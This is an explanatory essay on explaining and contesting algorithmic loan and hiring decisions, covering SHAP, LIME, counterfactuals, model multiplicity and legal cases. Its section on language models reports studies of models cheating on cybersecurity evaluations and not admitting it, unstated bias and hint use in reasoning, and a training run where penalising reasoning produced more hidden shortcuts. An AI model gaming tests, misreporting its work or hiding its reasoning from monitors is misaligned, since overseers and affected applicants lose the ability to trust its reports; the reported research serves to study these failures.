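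*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on methods, including SHAP, that divide the difference between a model's score and a baseline into a share for each feature, and that treat each feature on its own when features do not interact. If the models can be flexible enough, as most neural networks are, then for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. A feature's share alone therefore can't show whether raising that feature would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. No test based on the share can be guaranteed to beat random guessing across all such models.

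To see whether a theorem about all possible models matters for the ones developers actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They then tested whether attributions revealed the effect of changing a feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that only examine the model's behaviour close to one case did much better on some of the simpler datasets, but they also often failed.

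*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for much simpler models, whose only complication is one group of correlated features. It finds that attributing a model's output to groups of features can avoid the problem, though a lender would then find it hard to decide which feature in the group to name.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to models like Ana's, which add up a fixed number of points for each feature. For other models, they recommend testing a feature's effect directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. In one example, a test of whether small changes in ten features noticeably affected the output needed about 20,000 runs. Provided the output doesn't jump too abruptly, the test had a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect and no chance of a false alarm. This need not take long. In 2016, LIME could already run a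 fairly large model 5,000 times on a laptop in under three seconds.

Counterfactuals are easier to check, because the search for them involves querying the model directly. If the software reports that Ana would have passed with a debt ratio of 33 per cent, the lender can check this by running the model with that number. A counterfactual that passes this check is true of the model, but it may be a poor choice among many true ones.

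### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that how much this matters depends on whether the people giving and receiving the explanation want the same thing. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan may want one that is hard to challenge, particularly if the applicant suspects discrimination. The bank can get one without lying, by choosing the method, the settings, the baseline and even the model.

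Suppose Ana's lender worried that giving points for years at an address disadvantaged immigrants, who are more likely to have moved recently. If the lender compared Ana with the average applicant, her time at her address would be the second reason. It could leave that reason out by comparing her with the average approved applicant instead and listing only three reasons.

The choice of model gives a lender similar freedom. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on a medical dataset. The models performed about equally well and agreed on 94 per cent of cases, but SHAP's explanations could still differ for a patient on whom they agreed. On another dataset, SHAP's explanations looked much the same for a model that was 96 per cent accurate and a model trained on random answers.

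Some researchers conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal duties when the parties' interests conflict. An outside examiner who can run a lender's model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups.

This is good advice for regulators, but applicants rarely have such access, even though they are legally entitled to an explanation. A regulator could fix the method and baseline in advance, which would stop lenders from choosing whichever comparison suits them in each case, although they could still choose the model with the explanation in mind. There may be a sensible choice of method and baseline for a given purpose, though Bordt and colleagues would object that none is correct. Comparing Ana with people who only just passed shows what would have been enough, while comparing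 her with all applicants shows what is unusual about her.

### Finding faults

These methods have a better record when developers use them on their own models. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that most influenced the prediction, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

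In another experiment, a model sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and were unrelated to religion. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57 per cent. People with no training in machine learning improved the model considerably by using the explanations to choose words to remove. A lender could similarly discover that its model relied on an application number or some other irrelevant detail in its records.

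Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered, and LIME found more than 90 per cent of those features. This is evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful, but only for models that people can mostly understand without it.

An explanation can also reveal discrimination, as it did for the man in Finland who learned that he would have got his loan if he had been a woman. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result. Wachter and her colleagues expect statistics on large numbers of decisions to be better at finding systematic bias. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!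 Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, add that LIME and counterfactuals can reveal errors near a person's case without showing that the decision itself was wrong.

Explanations are therefore more useful for raising suspicions than for dismissing them. A developer who finds something odd in an explanation can investigate further, and a false alarm does little harm. But when a lender presents a harmless-looking explanation as proof that it treated Ana properly, she cannot investigate further to check it.

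### Readable models instead

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use models that people can read instead. As Slack and colleagues summarize her argument, post-hoc explanations are unreliable because they may not be faithful to the model and show correlations instead of the original computation. "Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", which introduced LIME, acknowledges that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. If an explanation leaves something out, a loan applicant cannot tell whether the missing part decided her case.

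The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, which is why they developed SHAP. Rudin disputes that there has to be a trade-off. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a simple model did about as well as a complex one on two medical datasets, which gives her a little support. But the datasets were small, and the results may not carry over to lending.

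A loss of accuracy would matter to applicants as well as lenders. If an opaque model made the right decision 81 per cent of the time and a readable one 80 per cent, the readable model would make 100 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants, and some of those would be wrongful refusals. However, a lender can train both kinds of model on the same past loans and compare them, so it should not be able to defend an opaque model by assuming it is more accurate. If the difference is negligible, it is hard to see what would justify leaving applicants with explanations they cannot check.

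Readable models also have limits. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a weighted sum with thousands of features, even if every weight is visible. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in settings where interests conflict.

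A readable model doesn't settle which reasons to give, either. The formula for Ana's decision fits on one line, but the lender can still change her second main reason by changing the baseline. If the lender also gave her the formula and the averages it used, she or an adviser could redo the calculation with another baseline and see which factors the lender's choice had made look less important.

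## Can a language model explain its own decision?

LIME and SHAP produce numbers, which somebody has to turn into reasons that an applicant can follow. A large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots, seems to remove that step because it can read an application, recommend a refusal and write out reasons in ordinary sentences. Those sentences are easier to read than the numbers but, like the numbers, they may not describe what produced the result.

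Most of the research concerns hiring. According to *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), companies use language models to evaluate, match and rank candidates, both for individual recruiters' one-off decisions and at scale. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes hiring in several stages, where a model summarises a résumé and a recruiter or another AI system relies on the summary. Mondaq notes that language models are also taking over intermediate steps in other business processes, even when an older kind of model still makes the final decision. Public examples that name the employer or lender are hard to find, so it is unclear how often a language model's output largely determines the decision.

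Suppose Ana's lender gave her file to a language model instead of using its formula. The model might write out its reasoning about her income and debts before recommending that the lender refuse her. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can influence the model's answer, but it may leave out other factors that also influenced the answer.

The lender might also ask the model for its reasons afterwards, perhaps because Ana has complained. The model then generates new text, which may not match the computation that produced the refusal. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about rules they had broken in cybersecurity tests, the models acknowledged the violations less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

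Finally, the lender might want a justification that Ana can check against her file and the lender's rules, such as "our limit for the debt-to-income ratio is 40 per cent, and yours is 45". She can verify this sentence regardless of what caused the refusal or whether the model wrote it before or after answering.

### Testing the stated reasons

Stated reasons can be unfaithful in two ways. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. A tester can look for both faults without seeing inside the model. For Ana, the test would go like this:

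1. Run her application 100 times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Record the decisions and the stated reasons. Suppose the model refuses her 80 times and nearly always cites her debt-to-income ratio.
2. Lower the ratio from 45 to 30 per cent, change nothing else, and run the application again. If refusals fall sharply, the ratio really mattered. If they stay near 80, the explanation was unsound.
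3. Restore the ratio and change something that the reasons never mention, such as her name. If refusals fall to 60, the name mattered and the explanation was incomplete.
4. Repeat the test on many other applications to see whether there is a pattern.

The last step needs some statistics. Suppose the tester changes the name on 1,000 applications, and 60 decisions switch from refusal to approval while 20 switch the other way. The new name has raised the approval rate by 4 percentage points. If names made no difference, the switches should go each way about equally often. McNemar's test, a standard check for this, gives (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20. Chance alone would produce a figure above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so a result of 20 means the name almost certainly mattered. The tester then reads the explanations for the 80 decisions that switched and counts how many cite the name. Anyone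 who tests dozens of features needs stronger evidence for each one, or some features that have no effect will appear to matter by chance.

Loan officers can also give reasons that don't reflect how they made a decision, but a language model is easier to investigate in one respect. Investigators can have the model judge Ana's file again under another name, with no memory of the first decision, which they can't do with an officer.

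### What the tests have found

According to Luo and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives a simple example based on that work. GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified nurse from short descriptions of a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders without changing the ages or the descriptions of character and skills, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The model did not give gender as a reason in any of its explanations. In one, it wrote that at 54 she probably had more experience, although the same age had not helped the man. The researchers wrote the questions to invite stereotypes, and the model is now old, so the example shows that this can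 happen but not how often.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a much larger test on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided which candidates to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. Another language model suggested features that might matter, and software then added or removed each feature and compared the decisions. The researchers flagged a feature if it changed decisions significantly but the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

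In the hiring test, which used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, five of the seven models favoured women, usually without citing gender. Five also favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. The effects were between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points. People usually worry about discrimination in the opposite direction, but a rejected man would have had just as much trouble discovering this bias from the stated reasons.

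One of the loan results resembles Ana's case. The researchers added a sentence about religious affiliation to 2,500 invented applications, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision switched. For one applicant, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other, although the ratio was the same.

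About a third of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues reported across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so those effects are less certain. The test also counted a model as citing gender if it wrote that gender was "not a factor", so a false denial could be counted as disclosure. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and they may behave differently.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit that added male and female Indian names to résumés, found no overall effect on the models' scores, unlike some other studies. But it found signs of differences for particular combinations of model and job, and it recommends that employers test their chosen model and decision rule together for each kind of job. By the same reasoning, a lender could not rely on another lender's finding of no effect.

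Researchers also disagree about how much it proves when a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic planted hints about the answers in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Zaman and Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that would fail Anthropic's criterion counted as faithful by other measures.

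This is a fair point about how the models work, but it does not help Ana much. If her name led the model to describe her debts more harshly, and that description led to the refusal, the written steps would have contributed to the decision, but she could not tell from them that her name had mattered.

Luo and colleagues also measured whether an explanation helps predict what the model would decide if the facts changed, which is more useful to know in practice. They used questions designed to provoke social bias and asked a second model to predict the first model's answers to altered versions, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated at most about a tenth of the prediction errors, so they gave little idea of what would have changed the result. The models tested were fairly small.

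### Penalising what a model writes

An accident at Google suggests that training a model not to mention anything improper in its reasoning can make matters worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a good grade on a task without doing it properly.

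Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

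According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids using the output of the systems that monitor its models' reasoning as a training signal. Training on such output could plausibly make a model's explanations of its decisions about people misleading. If a lender penalised its model for mentioning applicants' names, the model might stop mentioning them but make the same decisions, and an auditor who read only the explanations would conclude that names no longer affected the decisions.

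People may also have less reasoning to read in future, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### The Dutch authority's objection

According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines reject a language model's explanation of itself because the model cannot evaluate its own training or its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. A model asked for the square root of 9 may answer 3 and explain that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. This is true of the answer but doesn't describe the system that produced it.

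The draft also cites a 2024 paper for the claim that language models cannot explain themselves, but that claim may be too strong. When Arcuschin and colleagues did not flag a feature for a model, it was usually because the model's reasoning had cited that feature. Stated reasons therefore often include things that matter. But nobody can tell from the text alone when they do, so the authority is right not to accept the text as sufficient evidence.

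Mondaq calls this one of the strictest positions so far, and reads the draft as suggesting that lawful automated decisions may be practically impossible with an opaque language model. It argues that the law does not generally require a perfect technical reconstruction of a decision. A company can still explain which data and model version it used, which policies and controls applied, how it validated the model and how people can get a human review. Ana could use some of this, particularly the data and the policies, but none of it would tell her why the lender refused her, so it would probably not satisfy the EU court's ruling in CK's case.

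### A justification that the applicant can check

The authority's example also supports the opposite view. Someone who doubts that 3 is the square root of 9 can multiply 3 by 3 without knowing how the model found the answer. Appeal courts likewise review a judge's stated reasons, not what went on in the judge's head. Perhaps Ana, too, only needs reasons she can check.

This is largely right when the problem is a mistake in her file. If the refusal cites two missed payments, she can see that one is not hers, whether or not the payments influenced the model. But if something else caused the refusal, she could have the entry corrected and still not get the loan. She could also pay off debts that had made no difference. In one model, Luo and colleagues counted 25 factors whose influence the explanations overstated and 12 that had a hidden influence.

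A loan refusal is also unlike arithmetic, because a debt ratio of 45 per cent does not prove that Ana should be refused unless there is a rule, such as a limit of 40 per cent. Without a rule, the same ratio can justify either decision, as it did in Claude's reasoning about the loan applicant. Ana could confirm that every fact in such a justification was accurate and be no closer to knowing whether the lender had treated her fairly.

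Some of what a language model writes cannot be checked. An evaluation such as "adequate experience" is hard for an applicant to dispute, unlike a factual claim such as "four years as a nurse". *Bias in the Tails* generated nearly a million summaries of 1,073 résumés under different names. The names affected how the summaries evaluated the candidates more than they affected the facts taken from the résumés, and these differences carried over into hiring decisions.

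Some people may also get explanations that give them less to check than others get. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that rejects two equally qualified candidates. One, who has a stereotypically white male name, reads that the employer might reconsider once he fills a gap. The other, who has a stereotypically Black female name, reads only that she does not appear to meet the requirements, which gives her nothing to act on.

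Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the reasons. A second language model edits the application to remove the facts that the explanation did not give as reasons, and the first model then decides again without seeing the original application. If the explanation for Ana's refusal cited only her income and debts, the new decision could not depend directly on her name.

The researchers measured how closely the factors that changed an answer matched those cited as reasons in the explanations, with 1 being a perfect match. On questions with planted hints, deleting the material not cited as a reason raised this figure from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On the questions about social bias, the improvement was smaller and less certain. The method doesn't remove unsound reasons. It also treats facts as independent when they often are not, so deleting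 Ana's name would achieve little if the rest of her file still indicated her ethnicity.

A lender could instead take the decision away from the language model. Luo and colleagues discuss an existing method in which a model writes a small program that determines the answer, but they point out that hidden influences can still affect which program the model writes. A lender could avoid this by fixing the rule before receiving any applications and using the language model only to copy figures from applicants' documents into Ana's original formula. Ana could then check the figures against her documents and recalculate her score, and nobody would need to ask the language model for its reasons.

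## What does a person need in order to show that a decision is wrong?

An explanation can be accurate and clear but still not help anyone overturn a decision. If the lender tells Ana that missed payments lowered her score by 60 points, she knows what counted against her, but she still has to show that it shouldn't have. The evidence she needs depends on what went wrong, and it is rarely the information that would help her qualify next time.

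### Recourse and contestation need different counterfactuals

A counterfactual is useful for recourse if it involves something the applicant can change, such as her debts. Someone who contests a decision may need to know whether it depended on something that should not have counted, such as her race, sex or age. Huang and Grote point out that people can rarely change these characteristics, so a counterfactual that supports a complaint is usually useless as advice.

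Software that searches for recourse also selects the smallest change that would alter the decision, but size is the wrong test for a complaint. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. Even if the extra year is the smaller change, the counterfactual about race is the one that gives him grounds to object. Finding such a counterfactual may take many attempts. A model could still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Testing every combination of three such characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes seven runs of the model, and testing ten takes 1,023.

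An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send could give Kenji the advice about experience and leave out race. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking", and they would require the employer to give the explanation that best shows why it rejected him. Huang and Grote reply that this is too narrow, because Kenji has a complaint if changing his race would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason.

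### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is "normatively" incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can know this in advance, so the lender has to accept some risk of error. Suppose it lends to anyone with more than a 90 per cent chance of repaying. A refusal is then "epistemically" incorrect if the applicant's true details give her a better chance than that. If 93 of every 100 people with Ana's true details repay, refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she would not have repaid.

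The epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ, where x is Ana's true details, p(x) is the true chance that someone with those details repays, and τ is the lender's cutoff. The lender actually lends if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the details on file and p̂ is the model's estimate of p. An epistemic error must therefore come from a wrong file, a wrong estimate or both.

The paper ranks four kinds of error by how strong a reason each gives for reversing the decision, with the strongest first.

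| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | Ana would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Ana's true details meet the lender's standard | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about Ana or someone very similar | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
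| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for Ana or someone very similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

This approach is useful in practice because people settle most of these disputes by negotiation, and a lender can hardly reject an argument based on its own standards. But it leaves out some reasonable complaints. Ana might think that 90 per cent is too strict, or that points for years at an address are unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such ethical objections but deliberately set them aside.

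### Why explanations fall short

People often spot an error when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on the German Credit data. It refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the refusal looks absurd. But if the two applications deserve the same answer, the comparison shows only that one decision is wrong, and that may be the approval.

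In a counterexample from the paper, a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50 per cent. One applicant has a true chance of 20 per cent, which the model estimates at 40, so the lender refuses. A very similar applicant has a true chance of 26 per cent, which the model estimates at 52, so the lender approves. The refused applicant could point to the other's approval as proof of a mistake and would be right, but correcting the model's estimates would mean refusing them both.

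A surprising result from LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If a higher income should improve an applicant's chance of repaying but LIME shows that it lowers it, the model's estimates must be wrong for at least some similar applicants, provided that LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough. The decisions about all of them could still be right. For example, the model might put an applicant's chance of repaying at 80 per cent when it is really 60, but both figures could be high enough to get the loan.

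Anchors is a method that finds conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision for similar people. It might report that the lender refuses nearly everyone like Ana who has two missed payments. If it is a sound rule of thumb that people with steady jobs should get loans, and enough similar people have both a steady job and two missed payments, the model must be wrong about some of them, but not necessarily about Ana.

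All three results hold only if the rule of thumb is right, and it may not be. A lender can properly treat applicants of 17 and 18 differently, and a very high income sometimes comes from unstable self-employment. Most models also make errors somewhere, so finding an error near Ana's case is weak evidence that her refusal was wrong.

### The namesake's missed payment

Ana has much better evidence if one of the two missed payments on her file belongs to another person with the same name. Without that missed payment she would score 546, which is enough for the loan, so the refusal is wrong by the lender's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem for this kind of case assumes that the model's decision is correct when its input is accurate. The lender could dispute that assumption only by questioning the model it relies on.

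An error in the file shows that a decision is wrong only if correcting it would change the result. If the lender had recorded that Ana had lived at her address for one year instead of two, the correction would raise her score only to 526, and she would still be refused. Ana therefore has to see the values the lender used, prove the true one, and find out whether the correction changes the result. For the last step, the paper proposes "what-if" access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of inputs that she chooses.

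A counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what change would have led to a different decision, reveals errors in that person's data only by luck. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio or used old records. She would notice the error if the bank told her it would have approved her with a ratio below a limit she already meets, but the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. The bank would do better to ask applicants to confirm their records and then run the model again.

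### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices when they build a model, such as which past loans to train it on, and some of these choices are arbitrary. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give the same person different results. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set.

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 approve Ana and 65 refuse her. Depending on which decision is correct, either the 65 or the 35 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this lower bound is always the smaller of the two shares. The 35 per cent figure is an estimate, since another 100 models might split 30 to 70 or 40 to 60.

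The proof assumes that the lender's model is effectively a random pick from the equally good ones, so a lender with a sound reason to prefer its own model can reject the figure. It also assumes that Ana's details are correct. All 100 models use incorrect details while the namesake's payment is on her file, so she should have the file corrected before she asks for the count.

The bound of 0.35 means that at least 35 of the 100 models were wrong about Ana, not that there is a 35 per cent chance that this refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, the 35 models that approved her erred and the lender's own model was right. The bound would also be 0.35 if 65 models had approved her, although she would then have a much better case, so she should also ask how many models approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement among the kinds of evidence that can be enough to reverse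 a decision, but when most of the models refuse her, it seems to justify only a second look.

The count also depends on how the lender builds the set. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose the same measure, which they call the "conflict ratio". They train a model many times with different settings and keep the versions whose accuracy is close to the best. They tested this on artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict, so good models should have split evenly on them. Training 10,000 models on the same data missed much of this disagreement, but training 200 models, each on a different random sample of the data, revealed most of it. A lender that never varied its training data could therefore tell Ana that its models agreed about her when slightly different past loans would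 have produced models that disagreed.

A lender could also dispute which models count as equally good. In a test on American survey data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's 77.6 per cent. A looser limit is likely to produce more disagreement among the models. The researchers argue that the AI Act already calls for such information, because it requires developers to document accuracy for "specific persons". But that information would go to authorities and deployers, not to Ana, and the EU has postponed these duties.

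Similarly accurate models may disagree less often than the theory allows. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a system that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. They trained 78 similarly accurate models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models gave features quite different weights, but all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the people. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research also found that disagreement was greatest near the threshold and that it disproportionately affected minority groups. The choice of model probably matters for applicants like Ana, who is 24 points short when the average applicant scores 655.

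Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". This rule wrongly labelled 27.8 per cent of people who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with an average of 43 per cent for similar models used singly. But it also missed 31.1 per cent of those who did reoffend, up from 17 per cent. They defend this partly by the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. That principle is harder to apply to a loan, since a refusal is not a punishment. A lender that followed the rule would have to approve anyone approved by even one of its 100 models, and could reduce approvals by training fewer models.

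### Evidence the model never considered

Suppose Ana has bank statements showing that she has paid her rent on time for six years. The lender's formula does not use rent payments, so the statements cannot affect her score. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" if considering them would change the correct decision. They compare them to the early drafts and version history that a student produces when accused of cheating. For a loan, such evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a refusal is normatively wrong, because nobody can observe in advance whether the applicant will repay.

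They prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision-maker draws exactly the right conclusion from it, which a credit officer may not do. Applicants will also send only the evidence that helps them, so the officer has to guess what they left out. Since the lender has no model of how rent payments relate to repayment, Ana has to argue for their importance herself. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most willing to listen when their model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the person. Counting how many equally good models disagree would help identify those cases.

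According to the paper, the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The argument is most convincing for extra evidence, because the right to express a point of view would mean little if the deployer could ignore what the person sent. A right to an explanation less clearly includes running the model or learning how other models would have decided. The kind of counterfactual explanation that the EU court suggested in CK's case would let the deployer choose which data to vary.

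### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

How much evidence Ana needs depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision. They think a decision is contestable if people can get information that meets the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues are mainly interested in reversal, which is partly why they value explanations less. Proof that a missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name should get Ana's refusal reversed, while a 35 to 65 split among equally good models should at least get her a review.

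Discrimination shows why both papers are needed. If the lender would have approved Ana had she been a man, that is a very good reason to review the refusal, even though it doesn't prove that she would repay and so doesn't establish an epistemic error.

Even the right counterfactual may need other facts to support it. Kyle Behm's personality test results kept him out of several jobs. The relevant counterfactual was that he would have got an interview with a better result. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none.

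In other cases the model is reasonable but does not fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95 per cent of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5 per cent. To argue this, he has to know why the model treats a vegan diet as a risk and how his illness affects his iron levels.

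### What 168 legal cases suggest

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways a challenge can fail. In Ana's case, the lender might give no reasons, or give reasons she cannot check. She might have evidence but nowhere to take it, or the person who hears her case might follow no clear standard. Finally, the lender might admit its mistake and do nothing about it. Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on missing reasons and neglect the other four.

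To find out how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, mostly American, of which 120 had ended. A case counted as a success if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or court order for the claimant, or a regulator's finding against the defendant. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases in which they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had none. Explanations seemed to make little difference. Among claimants with access to evidence, those who got no explanation succeeded about as often as those who got a detailed one. The four claimants who had detailed explanations but no access to evidence all lost.

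As Stewart acknowledges, these figures can't show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and claimants may drop a case when the evidence shows nothing wrong. The 85 per cent success rate across all the resolved cases suggests that they are not typical disputes. Many of the cases were investigations or enforcement actions by public agencies, which can demand evidence that Ana could not.

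The classification of the cases may also exaggerate the difference. Stewart classified every case alone. When Stewart reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, the answer on access was the same in 47, but this shows only that one person was consistent. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Strong cases are more likely to contain such claims, so the strength of a case may have influenced whether it counted as having access. The text also describes three cases, including one against Macy's, as failures despite access, while the list of cases records no access for any of them. One table gives 1 success in 13 without access instead of 1 in 11.

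Some claimants without access may have lost for other reasons. Three of the listed cases, against Uber and Lyft, failed because of arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. Conversely, all six cases against online platforms failed although the claimants had full access. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and evidence doesn't help a claimant if the law offers no remedy. The study is most useful for showing where known cases fail, and it can't be used to predict how many more people would win if they all had access.

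### A right to query the model

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that made a decision about them. Within 30 days of a refusal, Ana could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the same version of the model. She would see the scores but not the model's workings. If a change that should not matter had a large effect on the score, the lender would have to justify that effect. In Stewart's invented example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She could appeal on those grounds, but the employer would have a chance to explain the difference before anyone reversed the decision.

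Ana would need only one query, changing two missed payments to one, to learn that the error was why she was denied the loan. Other people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote, who also favour a limited number of queries, would provide case workers to help them, like the experts Vredenburgh proposes. A case worker might have suggested that Behm test the effect of his personality score and that Yaojun mention his illness.

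Deployers will object that people could use the answers to game the system or copy the model. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to map a complicated model. This is less true of simple models. Ana's model gives fixed points for each of four features, so she could work out every weight with four queries. Fifty would be enough for a similar formula with 50 features, so the limit protects opaque models better than readable ones. A lender could answer only "approved" or "refused", which would reveal less but still give Ana the information she needs.

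Stewart also points to American fair housing law. Since 1968, pairs of testers who differ in a characteristic such as race have applied for the same homes under that law, and the feared gaming never happened. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those testers were finding out whether a landlord discriminated, not how to raise their own scores. For systems that detect fraud, Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests.

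Deployers could also cheat by making the system recognise test queries and answer them differently. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to the same trick. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators, and penalties like those for car makers that cheat on emissions tests.

A model's answers to queries may also reveal sensitive information about other people in the data behind it. Limiting the number of queries reduces this risk but makes each person less likely to find the evidence they need. Huang and Grote think the balance should depend on the stakes, and they leave open how much of a downside is tolerable.

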